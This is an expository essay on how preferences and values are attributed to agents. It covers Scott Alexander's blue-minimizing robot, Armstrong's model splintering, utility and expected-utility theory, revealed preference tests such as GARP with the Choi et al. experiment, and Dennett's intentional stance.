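# Attributing stable values to agents: levels of abstraction, idealisation, and conflicts between words and actions

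## What it means to describe an agent by its preferences

People explain and predict what others do by saying what they want. They say that a commuter leaves early because she would rather wait on the platform than miss her train, or that a cat scratches at the door because it wants to come in. They also say that a firm closes a plant because it values profit over size, and that a chess program gives up a pawn because it wants to capture the queen. In doing so, they treat each of these as an agent, meaning something that chooses among options, and describe it as ranking some options above others. Such a description is a value model, an account that attributes preferences or values to an agent and that people use to predict or explain what it does, or to act on its behalf.

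Like any model, a value model leaves things out. To build one, we choose a level of detail at which to describe the agent's behaviour, and we assume that its preferences persist from one occasion to the next and lead to action by some rule. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about what kind of fact, if any, such a model captures. Some think preferences are mental states that cause choices. Others think they are only patterns in choices, or a useful way of interpreting behaviour. Still others think people largely construct their preferences as they choose.

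### A robot that shoots at blue

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), Scott Alexander imagines a robot with a camera and a turret-mounted laser. At each moment it rolls forward a little, sweeps the camera across the scene and averages the colour values of the pixels. If the blue component of part of the scene passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at that part, and moves on. Someone who watched the robot without seeing its program would soon conclude that it was built to destroy blue objects. They might guess that it is a surgical robot that destroys cancer cells marked with blue dye, or that the US Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists who wear blue uniforms.

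That conclusion lets an observer predict, without knowing anything about pixels, that the robot will fire at a blue chair but not at a red one, and that a room will usually contain less blue after the robot has crossed it.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector, which throws a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of it. A machine whose goal was to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector. The robot instead shoots the hologram, without effect, every time it enters the room. Next he fits a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera. The robot doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, and now shoots at yellow things because they register as blue.

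Intelligence does not change an agent's behaviour unless it can control the agent's actions. Alexander gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence, which cannot read the source code and learns about the robot only by watching it. Like any other observer, the module concludes that the robot is a blue-minimizer. When the lens goes on, the module understands what has happened and is horrified, but it cannot stop the laser from hitting yellow things.

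The unhappy robot consults three advisers. One says that robots care only about status and power, and pretend to care about blue to impress allies. Another says that it contains two agents, one against blue and one against yellow, which might reach an agreement. A third thinks that it has the goal of minimising blue but lacks the techniques to pursue it. Alexander thinks each adviser is partly right, but that the mistake begins with the name "blue-minimizing robot". One could redefine the goal as minimising whatever the robot's present visual system represents as blue, except holograms. He likens this to overfitting a curve, which means fitting a formula so closely to the existing data points that it is no use for predicting the next one. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". In his view, if anyone had the goal of minimising blue, it was the department that ordered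 the machine, and attributing that goal to the robot is "a confusion of levels".

Ten years later, Stuart Armstrong (2021), in *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering*, asked what changes if engineers train the robot instead of writing its shooting rule by hand. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward, and they reward it for blasting blue objects. Armstrong thinks the robot would then look like a utility maximiser designed to minimise blue, though not designed very well. Yet the robot could fire the same shots in both cases, so observers who have seen only the shots cannot tell whether it has no goal or pursues one badly. Knowing how the robot was made may not settle the question either, because Alexander could reply that the reward expressed what the trainers wanted and that the goal is still theirs.

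Armstrong is mainly interested in how a better robot would behave. It would notice that the blue things are mostly cancer cells carrying a dye, that some cancer cells are not blue and some blue cells are healthy, and that its reward drops when it blasts too hard. It would infer that the reward was a rough proxy for destroying cancer cells, become cautious about the competing goals, and ask its programmers which one they meant. Armstrong admits that no ordinary reinforcement learner does this and that somebody would have to design the behaviour in. He calls the underlying difficulty model splintering. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he explains it as the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal, and compares it to the fate of the ether in physics. "Blue object" was a good enough target while blueness and cancer went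 together, but when a cell is blue or cancerous and not both, the old goal does not determine which property the robot should follow.

The same problem arises for a robot that really plans. In a comment on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai replaces Alexander's machine with one that behaves the same way but has a utility function, defined over a flat grid of cells with intrinsic colours. The world is not such a grid, so he asks what this robot actually wants.

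### Preference, value and utility

A preference is a ranking of one option above another that somebody attributes to an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as an evaluation that belongs to a person or group and makes a comparison. "Ann prefers trains to buses" meets all three conditions. "It will rain" is not an evaluation, "health is good" is not a comparison, and "trains are better than buses" leaves open whose ranking it is.

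A value is broader than a preference. It is a lasting standard of what matters to an agent, and many particular preferences follow from it. Someone who values honesty will prefer handing in a lost wallet to keeping it, and pointing out a cashier's mistake to pocketing the difference, even if she has never considered either case. We attribute values to agents because values extend to new cases like these, but this also gives the attribution more chances to be wrong. An agent usually has several values, and they conflict. A client choosing a design for a building may rank the proposals one way for cost and another way for beauty. Philosophers call these rankings partial preferences, and call the ranking that takes everything into account a total preference.

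For an agent's preferences to be coherent, they mainly need to be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent ranks at least one of them at least as high as the other. They are transitive if, whenever the agent ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, it also ranks C at least as high as A.

When both conditions hold, we can describe the agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns each option a number and gives preferred options higher ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holiday destinations as an example. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, and both to Amsterdam, we can number each city by counting how many of the three she ranks no higher than it, including the city itself. Amsterdam gets 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 3. The numbers 0, 5 and 1,000 would work equally well,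 because only their order matters.

If she instead prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff and her other preferences stay the same, a utility function u would need u(Amsterdam) < u(Bangkok), u(Bangkok) < u(Cardiff) and u(Cardiff) < u(Amsterdam). Together these imply that u(Amsterdam) is less than itself, so no such function exists. The counting rule also fails, because she now prefers each city to exactly one other. All three therefore get a 2, which wrongly represents her as indifferent between them.

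A utility function also cannot represent incomplete preferences. It assigns a number to each option, so for any two options it either ranks one higher or ranks them equal. But a person may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive.

Ordinary choices can produce cyclic preferences. James M. Joyce (2005), in *Decision Theory*, describes a shopper who prefers an expensive shirt to a moderately priced one for its style, the moderately priced shirt to a cheap one because it will last, and the cheap shirt to the expensive one because of the price. Joyce does not accept this as a rational cycle, because the shopper has three partial preferences and has not yet merged them into one judgement. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry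 on preferences reports a 1986 result by Steedman and Krause that no rule for deriving total preferences from partial ones can meet four plausible-looking conditions and always yield a complete and transitive ranking. An agent can rank options consistently on each thing she values and still have no coherent overall ranking.

The money pump is the best-known argument that cyclic preferences are a fault in the agent and not just a nuisance for the theorist. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap to a stamp she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start over. The argument assumes that she will keep paying for each swap regardless of what has happened before, but a collector who realises what the dealer is doing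 can stop trading without changing her preferences.

When options carry risk, an agent's ranking of the prizes doesn't settle how she ranks gambles over them. An even chance of prizes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, so it looks better than an even chance of prizes with utilities 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. But raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the prizes unchanged, and the second gamble then wins, by 5 to 3. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern removed this arbitrariness in 1944 by starting from preferences over the gambles themselves. If the original traveller is indifferent between a trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. They proved that an agent can be represented as ranking all gambles by expected utility (each prize's utility times its probability,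 added up) exactly when her preferences meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that whenever B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third prize, at the same probability, into two gambles never reverses their ranking. The resulting utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

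This theorem doesn't concern what goes on in the agent's head. Joyce stresses that rational agents only act as if they maximised expected utility, and need not even have the concept. An agent that acts from well-tuned habit can satisfy the four conditions as well as one that calculates every choice. The numbers also don't measure pleasure, although economists once used the word "utility" for that. Two travellers may rank every lottery the same way even if one is thrilled by Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option.

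Real people often violate the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives a version of an example that Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, with a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many also prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34. The second choice is the first with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, so by independence anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 should also prefer $2,400 on 34 tickets. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both choices. Decision theorists still disagree about whether people should change their preferences or the theory should drop the condition.

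### Idealisation and level of abstraction

A utility function can be a useful model of an agent even though few agents meet these conditions. Physicists use a similar simplification for gases. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, where R is a constant. The law assumes that molecules are points that take up no space and do not attract each other. Real molecules do take up space, but the law still works well for the air in a room. It becomes inaccurate at high pressure, where the size of the molecules starts to matter.

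This is idealisation, which *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) defines as intentionally introducing distortion into scientific theories. *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions* (Mäki, 2020) lists the ideal gas alongside *homo economicus*, the perfectly consistent chooser of economic theory. Scientists use both even though they contradict known facts.

Modelling preferences with a utility function can introduce this kind of distortion. Suppose a woman who takes her coffee without sugar is offered 1,000 cups. The first contains no sugar, and each of the others contains one grain more than the cup before. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, so a utility function would have to give every cup the same number. But she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. We can correct the model by adding a term, much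 as physicists do with the gas law. The term is a threshold δ, and she prefers X to Y only when u(X) − u(Y) is greater than δ. The new model fits her preferences better, but it has one more quantity to estimate.

The comparison with gases is weaker for people and animals. Physicists know enough about molecules to work out where the ideal gas law will fail, and anyone who reads the robot's program can likewise foresee the trouble with holograms and lenses. Nobody has such a program for people or animals, so when a prediction about them fails, the modeller cannot tell from the failure alone whether the idealisation has reached its limit or she attributed the wrong preferences.

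Abstraction only leaves detail out of a description, whereas idealisation adds something false. A level of abstraction is the set of distinctions a description keeps. Wentworth's *What is Abstraction?* contrasts a model of a gas that includes all the molecules with one that keeps only the temperature and a few other numbers, which is enough for questions about pressure and volume. The robot can be described using at least three levels: pixel values and a threshold, coloured objects in a room, or the purposes of a government department. "It destroys blue objects" belongs to the second level. Alexander objects that observers attribute one of the department's purposes to a machine that contains only the threshold.

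Inferring goals from the detailed level is no easier. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth gives the example of *E. coli*, a single-celled bacterium that swims towards sugar. Biologists describe it with simple dynamical systems, but they have no method for extracting from these the goals, or the picture of its surroundings, that one might attribute to the cell. Whether some level is the right one for determining an agent's values is a further question that needs a more formal account of levels.

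### What a value model presupposes

Whoever says what an agent wants has already taken a position on five other matters, often without noticing.

1. A boundary around the agent. Somebody has to decide what belongs to the agent and what to its surroundings. If Alexander's intelligent side module is the agent, the laser is a limb that will not obey it; if the agent is the whole machine, the module is a passenger with opinions.

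2. A way of describing the options. Joyce requires descriptions detailed enough to settle everything the agent cares about for its own sake, and holds that mere rewording should make no difference. For most people it does: given $300, they take a further $100 over a coin toss for $200 or nothing, but given $500 and told to hand some back, they toss a coin between losing $200 and losing nothing sooner than return $100, although the final sums are the same in both cases. A modeller who treats the two wordings as different options saves the agent's consistency, but if she does this every time, no behaviour will ever count against her model.

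3. Stability over time and context. A preference inferred on Monday is of no use for prediction unless it still holds on Tuesday and in the next room. Physicians, in a study that Joyce cites, were less likely to prescribe ibuprofen when they could also prescribe piroxicam, an inferior drug, than when they could not. If people often lack stored preferences and form them on the spot, such cases will be common.

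4. Beliefs. Actions depend on what the agent takes to be true as well as on what it wants. A diner who thinks he is in a cheap café prefers salmon to steak, learns that snails are on the menu, concludes that the restaurant must be a good one, and orders the steak. A modeller who ignored his beliefs would record a change of taste where there was only a change of mind about the kitchen.

5. A planner. This is the rule, rational or flawed, that turns preferences into actions. Human planning departs from rationality in systematic ways, and Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone cannot resolve the ambiguity that this creates. Give Alexander's robot a perfect planner, and it wants to fire at whatever registers as blue; give it a poor one, and it may want a world without blue and be going about it badly.

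## The view that preferences are patterns in choice

One way to avoid choosing a planner is to make no claim about what produces the behaviour. On this view, saying that Ann prefers trains to buses means only that she takes the train, or would take it, when she could have taken the bus. She need not enjoy trains or think them better. Alexander's robot likewise prefers to fire at whatever registers as blue, just in the sense that it regularly does so.

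Economists call this view revealed preference theory. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, thinks the name is unfortunate because it suggests that choices are evidence of a state of mind. For a strict defender of the theory, a preference is nothing more than the pattern in the choices. Only some sets of choices form the right kind of pattern, so we can test whether someone has preferences in this sense. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran such a test in a large experiment, using a method that grew out of economic theory of the 1930s.

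### Testing choices for consistency

The American economist Paul Samuelson began this programme in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by preferences and utility, but widely believed that nobody could measure utility. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024), Samuelson wanted to do without both and to base the theory of demand on restrictions on what people observably buy. His main restriction was the weak axiom of revealed preference: if a consumer buys bundle B when she could have afforded a different bundle C, then whenever she buys C, she cannot afford B. In symbols, if she buys B at prices p and C at prices q, and p · B ≥ p · C, then q · B > q · C, where p · B is the cost of B at prices p. According to lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac, Samuelson allowed by 1947 that his approach and the older one could complement each other.

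Suppose a loaf of bread costs 1 and a cheese costs 2. A buyer spends 10 on two loaves and four cheeses, although four loaves and two cheeses would have cost only 8. Later the prices are swapped, and she spends 10 on four loaves and two cheeses, although her earlier purchase would now have cost only 8. Each bundle is revealed preferred to the other, which violates Samuelson's axiom.

No stable utility function that rises with more goods can fit these two purchases. At the first prices she could also have afforded (4, 3), which costs exactly 10, so u(2, 4) ≥ u(4, 3) > u(4, 2). At the second prices she could have afforded (3, 4), so u(4, 2) ≥ u(3, 4) > u(2, 4), which contradicts the first result. We have to assume that utility rises with more goods because a function that gave every bundle the same number would fit any purchases, and that it is stable because a buyer whose tastes changed between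 the two purchases has done nothing inconsistent.

Samuelson's axiom compares bundles only two at a time, so it misses longer cycles. Suppose a man spends $2 on one piece of fruit each day. On Monday an apple costs $2, a pear $1 and a fig $3, and he buys the apple. On Tuesday a pear costs $2, a fig $1 and an apple $3, and he buys the pear. On Wednesday a fig costs $2, an apple $1 and a pear $3, and he buys the fig. He has chosen the apple over the pear, the pear over the fig and the fig over the apple. Yet no two of his purchases conflict, because he could not afford the apple when he bought the pear, and the same holds for the other pairs.

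In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker strengthened Samuelson's conditions, and Choi and colleagues use a later version called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Let xᵢ be the bundle that someone buys at prices pᵢ. Then xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ if pᵢ · xᵢ ≥ pᵢ · xⱼ, and revealed preferred to xⱼ if a chain of such comparisons leads from xᵢ to xⱼ. GARP requires that whenever xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, pⱼ · xⱼ ≤ pⱼ · xᵢ. If someone's purchases rank one bundle at least as high as another, she must never buy the second when the first would have cost her less. The man with the fruit fails this test because his purchases rank the apple above the fig by way of the pear, yet on Wednesday he paid 2 for a fig when an apple cost 1.

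Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function u under which every purchase was the best the buyer could afford: u(x) ≤ u(xᵢ) for every bundle x with pᵢ · x ≤ pᵢ · xᵢ. This function also increases with the quantity of goods, has no jumps, and gives the average of two bundles a utility at least as high as the average of their utilities. Conversely, anyone who maximises a utility function that increases with the quantity of goods will satisfy GARP.

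As an example of such a function, suppose the buyer of bread and cheese had taken (4, 3) at the first prices and (3, 4) at the second. Each bundle costs 10 when she buys it and 11 at the other prices, so she never chose one when she could have afforded the other, and GARP holds. One function that fits is u(x, y) = min(x + 2y, 2x + y), which is the cost of a bundle at whichever of the two price lists makes it cheaper. She could not afford anything that scores above 10 on either occasion, and both her purchases score exactly 10. Other functions also fit, including some that rank (4, 3) above (3, 4), because she never had to choose between those two bundles.

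GARP is all or nothing, so a single careless purchase is enough to fail it. Afriat later proposed an efficiency index that measures how badly someone fails. It shrinks every budget to a fraction e of its size, with e between 0 and 1, so that xᵢ counts as directly revealed preferred to xⱼ only if e(pᵢ · xᵢ) ≥ pᵢ · xⱼ. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear.

For the first buyer, each comparison counts only if e × 10 ≥ 8, or e ≥ 0.8. When e is above 0.8, both comparisons count and contradict each other. At exactly 0.8, the shrunken budget of 8 just covers the rejected bundle, so she could be indifferent between the two and there is no contradiction. Her index is therefore 0.8, and we can say that she wasted up to a fifth of her money. A dealer who knew her habits could buy (4, 2) for 8 at the first prices and sell it to her for 10 at the second, then buy (2, 4) for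 8 at the second prices and sell it to her for 10 at the first. This is the same money pump as in the stamp collector example, and the dealer would make a total profit of 4.

### How consistent people are

Choi and colleagues recruited 1,182 adults from an online panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices. In every round the screen showed a straight line, and each position on it was a way of dividing points between a blue account and a red one. The participant clicked on the division she wanted, and the computer picked one account at random. She earned only the points in that account. At the end the computer drew one of the 25 rounds, and the researchers paid her a euro for every four points she had earned in it.

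The slope of the line sets the exchange rate between blue and red points. If the line runs from 100 blue points to 50 red ones, getting one more red point means giving up two blue ones. The slopes varied at random, so people had many opportunities to contradict themselves.

The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove a person's contradictions. Choi and colleagues found no violations in 22.8 percent of participants. Including these, 45.2 percent scored above 0.95, a cut-off that the economist Hal Varian had suggested, though there is no natural point at which someone becomes consistent enough. The researchers also simulated 25,000 people who chose at random. These averaged 0.659, and all of them violated GARP. The participants were therefore much more consistent than random choosers, but for most of them a utility function is an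 idealisation that fits their choices only approximately.

Older participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes. Among households with similar income and education, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more wealth. This is a correlation in a sample of about 500 households, so it doesn't show that consistent choices make people wealthier. But it held up after further controls, such as past income, which suggests that the score measures something that matters outside the experiment.

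That is useful to a revealed preference theorist, but Choi and colleagues interpret the score in a way that a strict theorist could not. They treat it as a sign of decision-making ability, which is a fact about the person and not just about her choices. They also warn that someone may score well by following a simple rule that hides her "true" preferences, whereas on the strict view she has no preferences beyond the patterns in her choices.

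Someone can also score high without choosing sensibly. A participant who always puts every point in the blue account gets a perfect 1, even in rounds where red points are cheaper and the red account is just as likely to pay out. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added to each person's choices their mirror image, with the two accounts swapped, and scored the combined set. The average score fell to 0.733. The theory allows people to have any preferences that are consistent, so the drop doesn't count against it.

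### Staying neutral about psychology

Several philosophers have recently defended this approach because it lets a theorist leave open how agents decide. Johanna Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people sometimes deliberate at length and sometimes act from habit, on impulse or out of a sense of obligation. Researchers have also applied decision theory successfully to rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If preferences are patterns in choice, one theory can cover all of these agents, provided that each responds consistently to what it believes or registers about its options.

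Thoma also argues that the theory is more plausible as a description of behaviour than of minds. In one of her examples, a woman drinks coffee because she likes the taste, but has tea on the day of an important meeting to keep calm. To represent both choices by one consistent ranking, a theorist has to describe the options in detail, such as "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting". The woman probably never formed such detailed preferences, and on a quiet day she just wanted coffee. The detailed ranking is fine as a summary of her behaviour, but doubtful as an account of what went on in her mind.

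Vredenburgh extends the approach to firms. A firm in a competitive market has to pursue profit to survive, because of its customers, creditors and rivals. To predict that it will close a plant that loses money, we don't need to know whether any of its managers care about profit for its own sake. The prediction also doesn't depend on the discussions that lead to the decision, which may be quite different in different firms.

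Christopher Clarke defends the approach by treating "preference" as a technical term. As Beck reports his view, an economist who says that someone prefers X to Y means only that the person would choose X in certain circumstances where Y is available. Beck adds that the economist can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine, and mean something about her own mind, without being inconsistent, as long as she keeps the two uses of the word separate. According to Vredenburgh, Clarke also thinks that scientists should choose between the meanings according to their purpose. This makes the approach easier to defend, because a theorist can adopt it for markets without denying that people have other kinds of preference.

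Beck doubts that neutrality favours revealed preference theory. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, without specifying how a particular brain realises it. They can therefore call preferences mental states and still cover agents that work in very different ways. Beck argues that they can also explain more than revealed preference theorists can. Suppose we watch the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea then fits everything we have seen, but it misdescribes the mechanism that produces her choices.

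This is a serious problem for anyone who identifies preferences with the choices an agent has actually made. It is less serious for Thoma, who also counts what an agent would choose. The woman would choose tea before a meeting, so the simple function is wrong on Thoma's view too. But the theorist then has to make claims about choices that nobody has observed, and the recorded choices may be a poor guide to those.

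### Choices depend on beliefs

In another example of Thoma's, which Beck retells, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. Like the diner who switched to steak, she acted on a belief as well as a taste, so an observer who concludes that she prefers wasabi will probably be wrong about what she eats next. Critics such as Daniel Hausman conclude that a preference cannot be the same thing as a choice. Hausman holds that preferences are overall comparative judgements that combine with beliefs to cause choices.

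The objection matters little in the Dutch experiment, where everyone received the same information about the odds and payoffs. It also doesn't arise in standard consumer models, which assume that buyers know all they need to about the goods. It matters more in most other settings, where people's beliefs differ and are often mistaken.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts part of the objection. Thoma proposes a limited mentalism, which uses the agent's beliefs only to describe the options she chooses between. In Beck's summary, the description must fit what the agent believes about her options and mention any feature she perceives whose presence or absence would change her choice. On this view, Sam chose something she took to be avocado cream, and her preference still consists in which option she picks.

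Beck replies that this reintroduces motives. If believing that a dish contains avocado changes what Sam picks, the obvious explanation is that she cares about avocado. He thinks Thoma's theorist uses the same information about motives as everyone else, under a different name.

But a theorist can find out that a label changes what Sam eats without knowing why. She could put the labels "wasabi" and "avocado" on identical bowls and count how often Sam takes each. This seems enough to let Thoma keep her definition of preference. However, Thoma has to give up some of Samuelson's original ambition, because choices alone are no longer sufficient evidence if the theorist also needs to know what people think they are choosing.

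### Whether preferences can explain choices

Mateusz Bagiński and Nora Ammann discuss a different difficulty in their dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*. One of them complains that expected utility theory has led people to give explanations such as "the agent did X because they have an X-shaped value", forgetting that they inferred the value from the agent's choices. If Ann's preference for trains just means that she takes them, it cannot explain why she takes them.

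Some revealed preference theorists agree. Ken Binmore, an economist whom Vredenburgh quotes, calls it the "Causal Utility Fallacy" to think that someone chooses b over a because b has more utility for her. Theorists assign b the higher utility because she chooses it. A utility function can still be useful on this view, because it can constrain choices beyond those used to build it. If we fit one to a Dutch participant's first 24 choices, it may rule out some options for the 25th. But it cannot explain why she would keep choosing in the same way.

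In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2019) argues that Binmore concedes too much, because an explanation need not identify a cause. She adopts a unificationist account, on which we explain facts by showing that many of them follow from a few general patterns. A single ranking that accounts for hundreds of purchases would do this, even if it only describes them.

In her later paper she argues that preferences can also be causes, if we understand them as dispositions to choose. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which dogs and cats live on a grid. Each animal stays where it is if the share of its own kind among its neighbours reaches a threshold, and otherwise moves to the nearest free cell where it does. When the two groups are of similar size and share a threshold, the animals end up segregated if the threshold is above one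 third, and no clear pattern emerges if it is below. Segregation therefore occurs even at a threshold of 40 percent, when each animal would accept being in a local minority.

Changing the threshold changes the outcome, so on a widely held account of causation the threshold is one of its causes. The animals' reasons make no difference to the outcome. Some might dislike the other group, and others might want a mixed neighbourhood with a reasonable number of their own kind. Schelling's model is very simple, and Vredenburgh uses it only to show that explanations of this sort are possible. She admits that if we want to know why an individual made one choice, that individual's reasons usually explain more. Explaining the town's segregation by the animals' dispositions to move isn't circular, because the segregation is a different fact from any animal's disposition, but this reply doesn't help much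 when we say that one dog moved because it was disposed to.

Beck objects that preferences cannot be causes if they are just choices. Someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. If we changed only her choice between the drinks, for instance by redirecting her hand to the tea at the last moment, we would not expect her to pick a different coin toss. To change both choices, we would have to change whatever produces them, which critics of the theory say is her preference.

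Vredenburgh's dispositions avoid this problem, because changing a disposition changes a whole range of choices at once. But this makes it less clear how dispositions differ from mental states described in very general terms. She answers that some dispositions depend on the agent and its surroundings together, so we would be wrong to look for the whole disposition in the agent's mind. She borrows an example from Herbert Simon, in which an ant takes a winding path home across a beach. The path is complicated because the beach is, and the ant may need only a rough sense of direction and a way around obstacles.

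The disagreement also affects what evidence researchers should collect. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that the fair won't happen, while Vince hates Christmas fairs and would give nothing in any case. Tony's regret is a reason to expect him to contribute if his neighbours did. A theorist who counted only choices would have to wait until the neighbours gave to see whether Tony did too.

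## The view that preferences are an interpretation of behaviour

To predict from Tony's regret what he will do about next year's fair, an observer attributes a desire and a belief to him and assumes that he acts sensibly given both. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) argued that we treat people, animals and even some machines this way, and that we are entitled to whenever it works. The desires and beliefs belong to an interpretation of the agent's behaviour as a whole, and need not match separate items inside the agent. We judge the interpretation by what it lets us predict and explain.

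### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's main example is a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to know its next move. She could try three methods, which he calls stances.

From the physical stance, she would start with the machine's physical state and apply the laws of nature, following the energy through the circuits until the printer typed a move. This would work in principle, but no one could keep track of so many components. People mostly take this stance towards a computer when something is wrong with it, as when they predict that it won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

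From the design stance, she would ignore the circuits and use the program. If she knows the instructions, she can follow them herself to work out the computer's reply. She can do this at different levels of detail, treating the smallest working parts as transistors, multipliers or routines that generate strategies. Her prediction assumes that each part works as designed, so it can be wrong if a component has burnt out.

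The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict in this way. That leaves the intentional stance, in which the opponent credits the computer with goals, such as checkmate, winning her pieces and defending its own, and with information about the position and perhaps about her, such as that she cannot see four moves ahead. She then works out the most rational legal move for a player with those goals and that information, and predicts that the computer will make it.

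This prediction is riskier than the other two because it assumes that the machine is both working and well designed. It can fail if the program has a weakness, if no single move is best, or if the opponent is a weaker player than the machine and cannot find the best move. People still use it because it is often the only method they can manage. They can also change stances without contradicting themselves. Someone might take the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

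Dennett claims only that we can predict the computer's behaviour by ascribing desires to it, so he thinks doubts about whether it really has desires are misplaced. If we call the desires "goal-specifications" instead, we make the same calculation and get the same prediction.

### Charity and mistakes

Suppose a mouse has a choice of two mouseholes, with a cat waiting at one and cheese at the other. We expect it to go for the cheese because we assume it wants to eat, wants to avoid the cat, and can see which is which. But going for the cheese would also fit a mouse that wants to be eaten and has mistaken the cheese for the cat. Any action fits some desire if we are free to choose which beliefs to attribute to the agent.

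To exclude the second reading, we must assume that the mouse is roughly rational. Dennett makes the same point about beliefs. If we attribute several beliefs to someone but allow that she may believe nothing that follows from them, we cannot rule out her doing something utterly stupid, so we cannot predict anything she will do. In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis defended similar requirements, known as the principle of charity. Davidson held that an interpreter must find a speaker largely consistent, and largely right about the world as the interpreter sees it, before assigning him any beliefs at all. Lewis held that the interpreter should attribute the beliefs and desires that the person ought to have, given his life so far, and that these should make his actions reasonable.

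The interpreter cannot derive the principle of charity from the behaviour, since she needs it to interpret the behaviour. Dennett looks to natural selection for support. If we found creatures on another planet and had reason to think they had evolved, we could expect them to respond sensibly to common events around them. We could work out what they need to survive, and from that what they probably want and notice. He admits that the attributions of belief and desire would still depend on each other, and that only the creatures' needs, the regularities in their behaviour and the assumption of good design would constrain them.

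This makes ordinary mistakes hard to describe. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay on Dennett's papers of the 1970s and early 1980s, Stephen Stich (2011) imagines an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. He may have made a slip calculating by hand, or seen an asteroid through the window and forgotten to allow for its gravity. We give explanations like these all the time, but neither could be true of an ideally rational agent.

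Stich finds the same problem with desires. A man who is badly allergic to chocolate buys a bar at the checkout and eats it, knowing that he will have hives for a week. Another man dislikes hot weather but spends his holiday in the Nevada desert, looking for a spider to add to his collection. The first man's desire for chocolate seems irrational, and the collector's desire for the spider is at least not one that he *ought* to have. If we may attribute only the desires that an agent ought to have, we must deny that either man wants what he is plainly trying to get.

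Dennett said that when a prediction fails, we first look for a belief we missed or a goal we misjudged, and question the agent's rationality only later. Stich thinks this is wrong about everyday life. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him too little change, he supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him out of two cents.

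We do look for hidden beliefs and motives when someone makes a mistake we can't imagine making ourselves. In another of Stich's examples, Otto has to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. He sees the light and remembers the instruction, but says it never occurred to him to act on it. Nobody would accept this as an excuse. Stich therefore prefers a version of charity he finds in W. V. Quine, in which we imagine ourselves in the other person's position, with our own familiar failings.

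He also doubts that evolution supports the stricter version. An animal that gets sick from one food and then avoids everything that looks like it will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may well outlive a rival whose beliefs are more accurate.

### Patterns that are real but noisy

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives an account of attribution that leaves more room for error. Dennett compares beliefs with centres of gravity, which are mathematical points that nobody could find by taking an object apart. One critic objected to the comparison because centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and another because they are real. Dennett thinks it is better to judge such abstract objects by their usefulness. The centre of the smallest sphere that contains all the socks he has ever lost is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but no science has any use for it. We take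 centres of gravity seriously because they help us to represent real forces.

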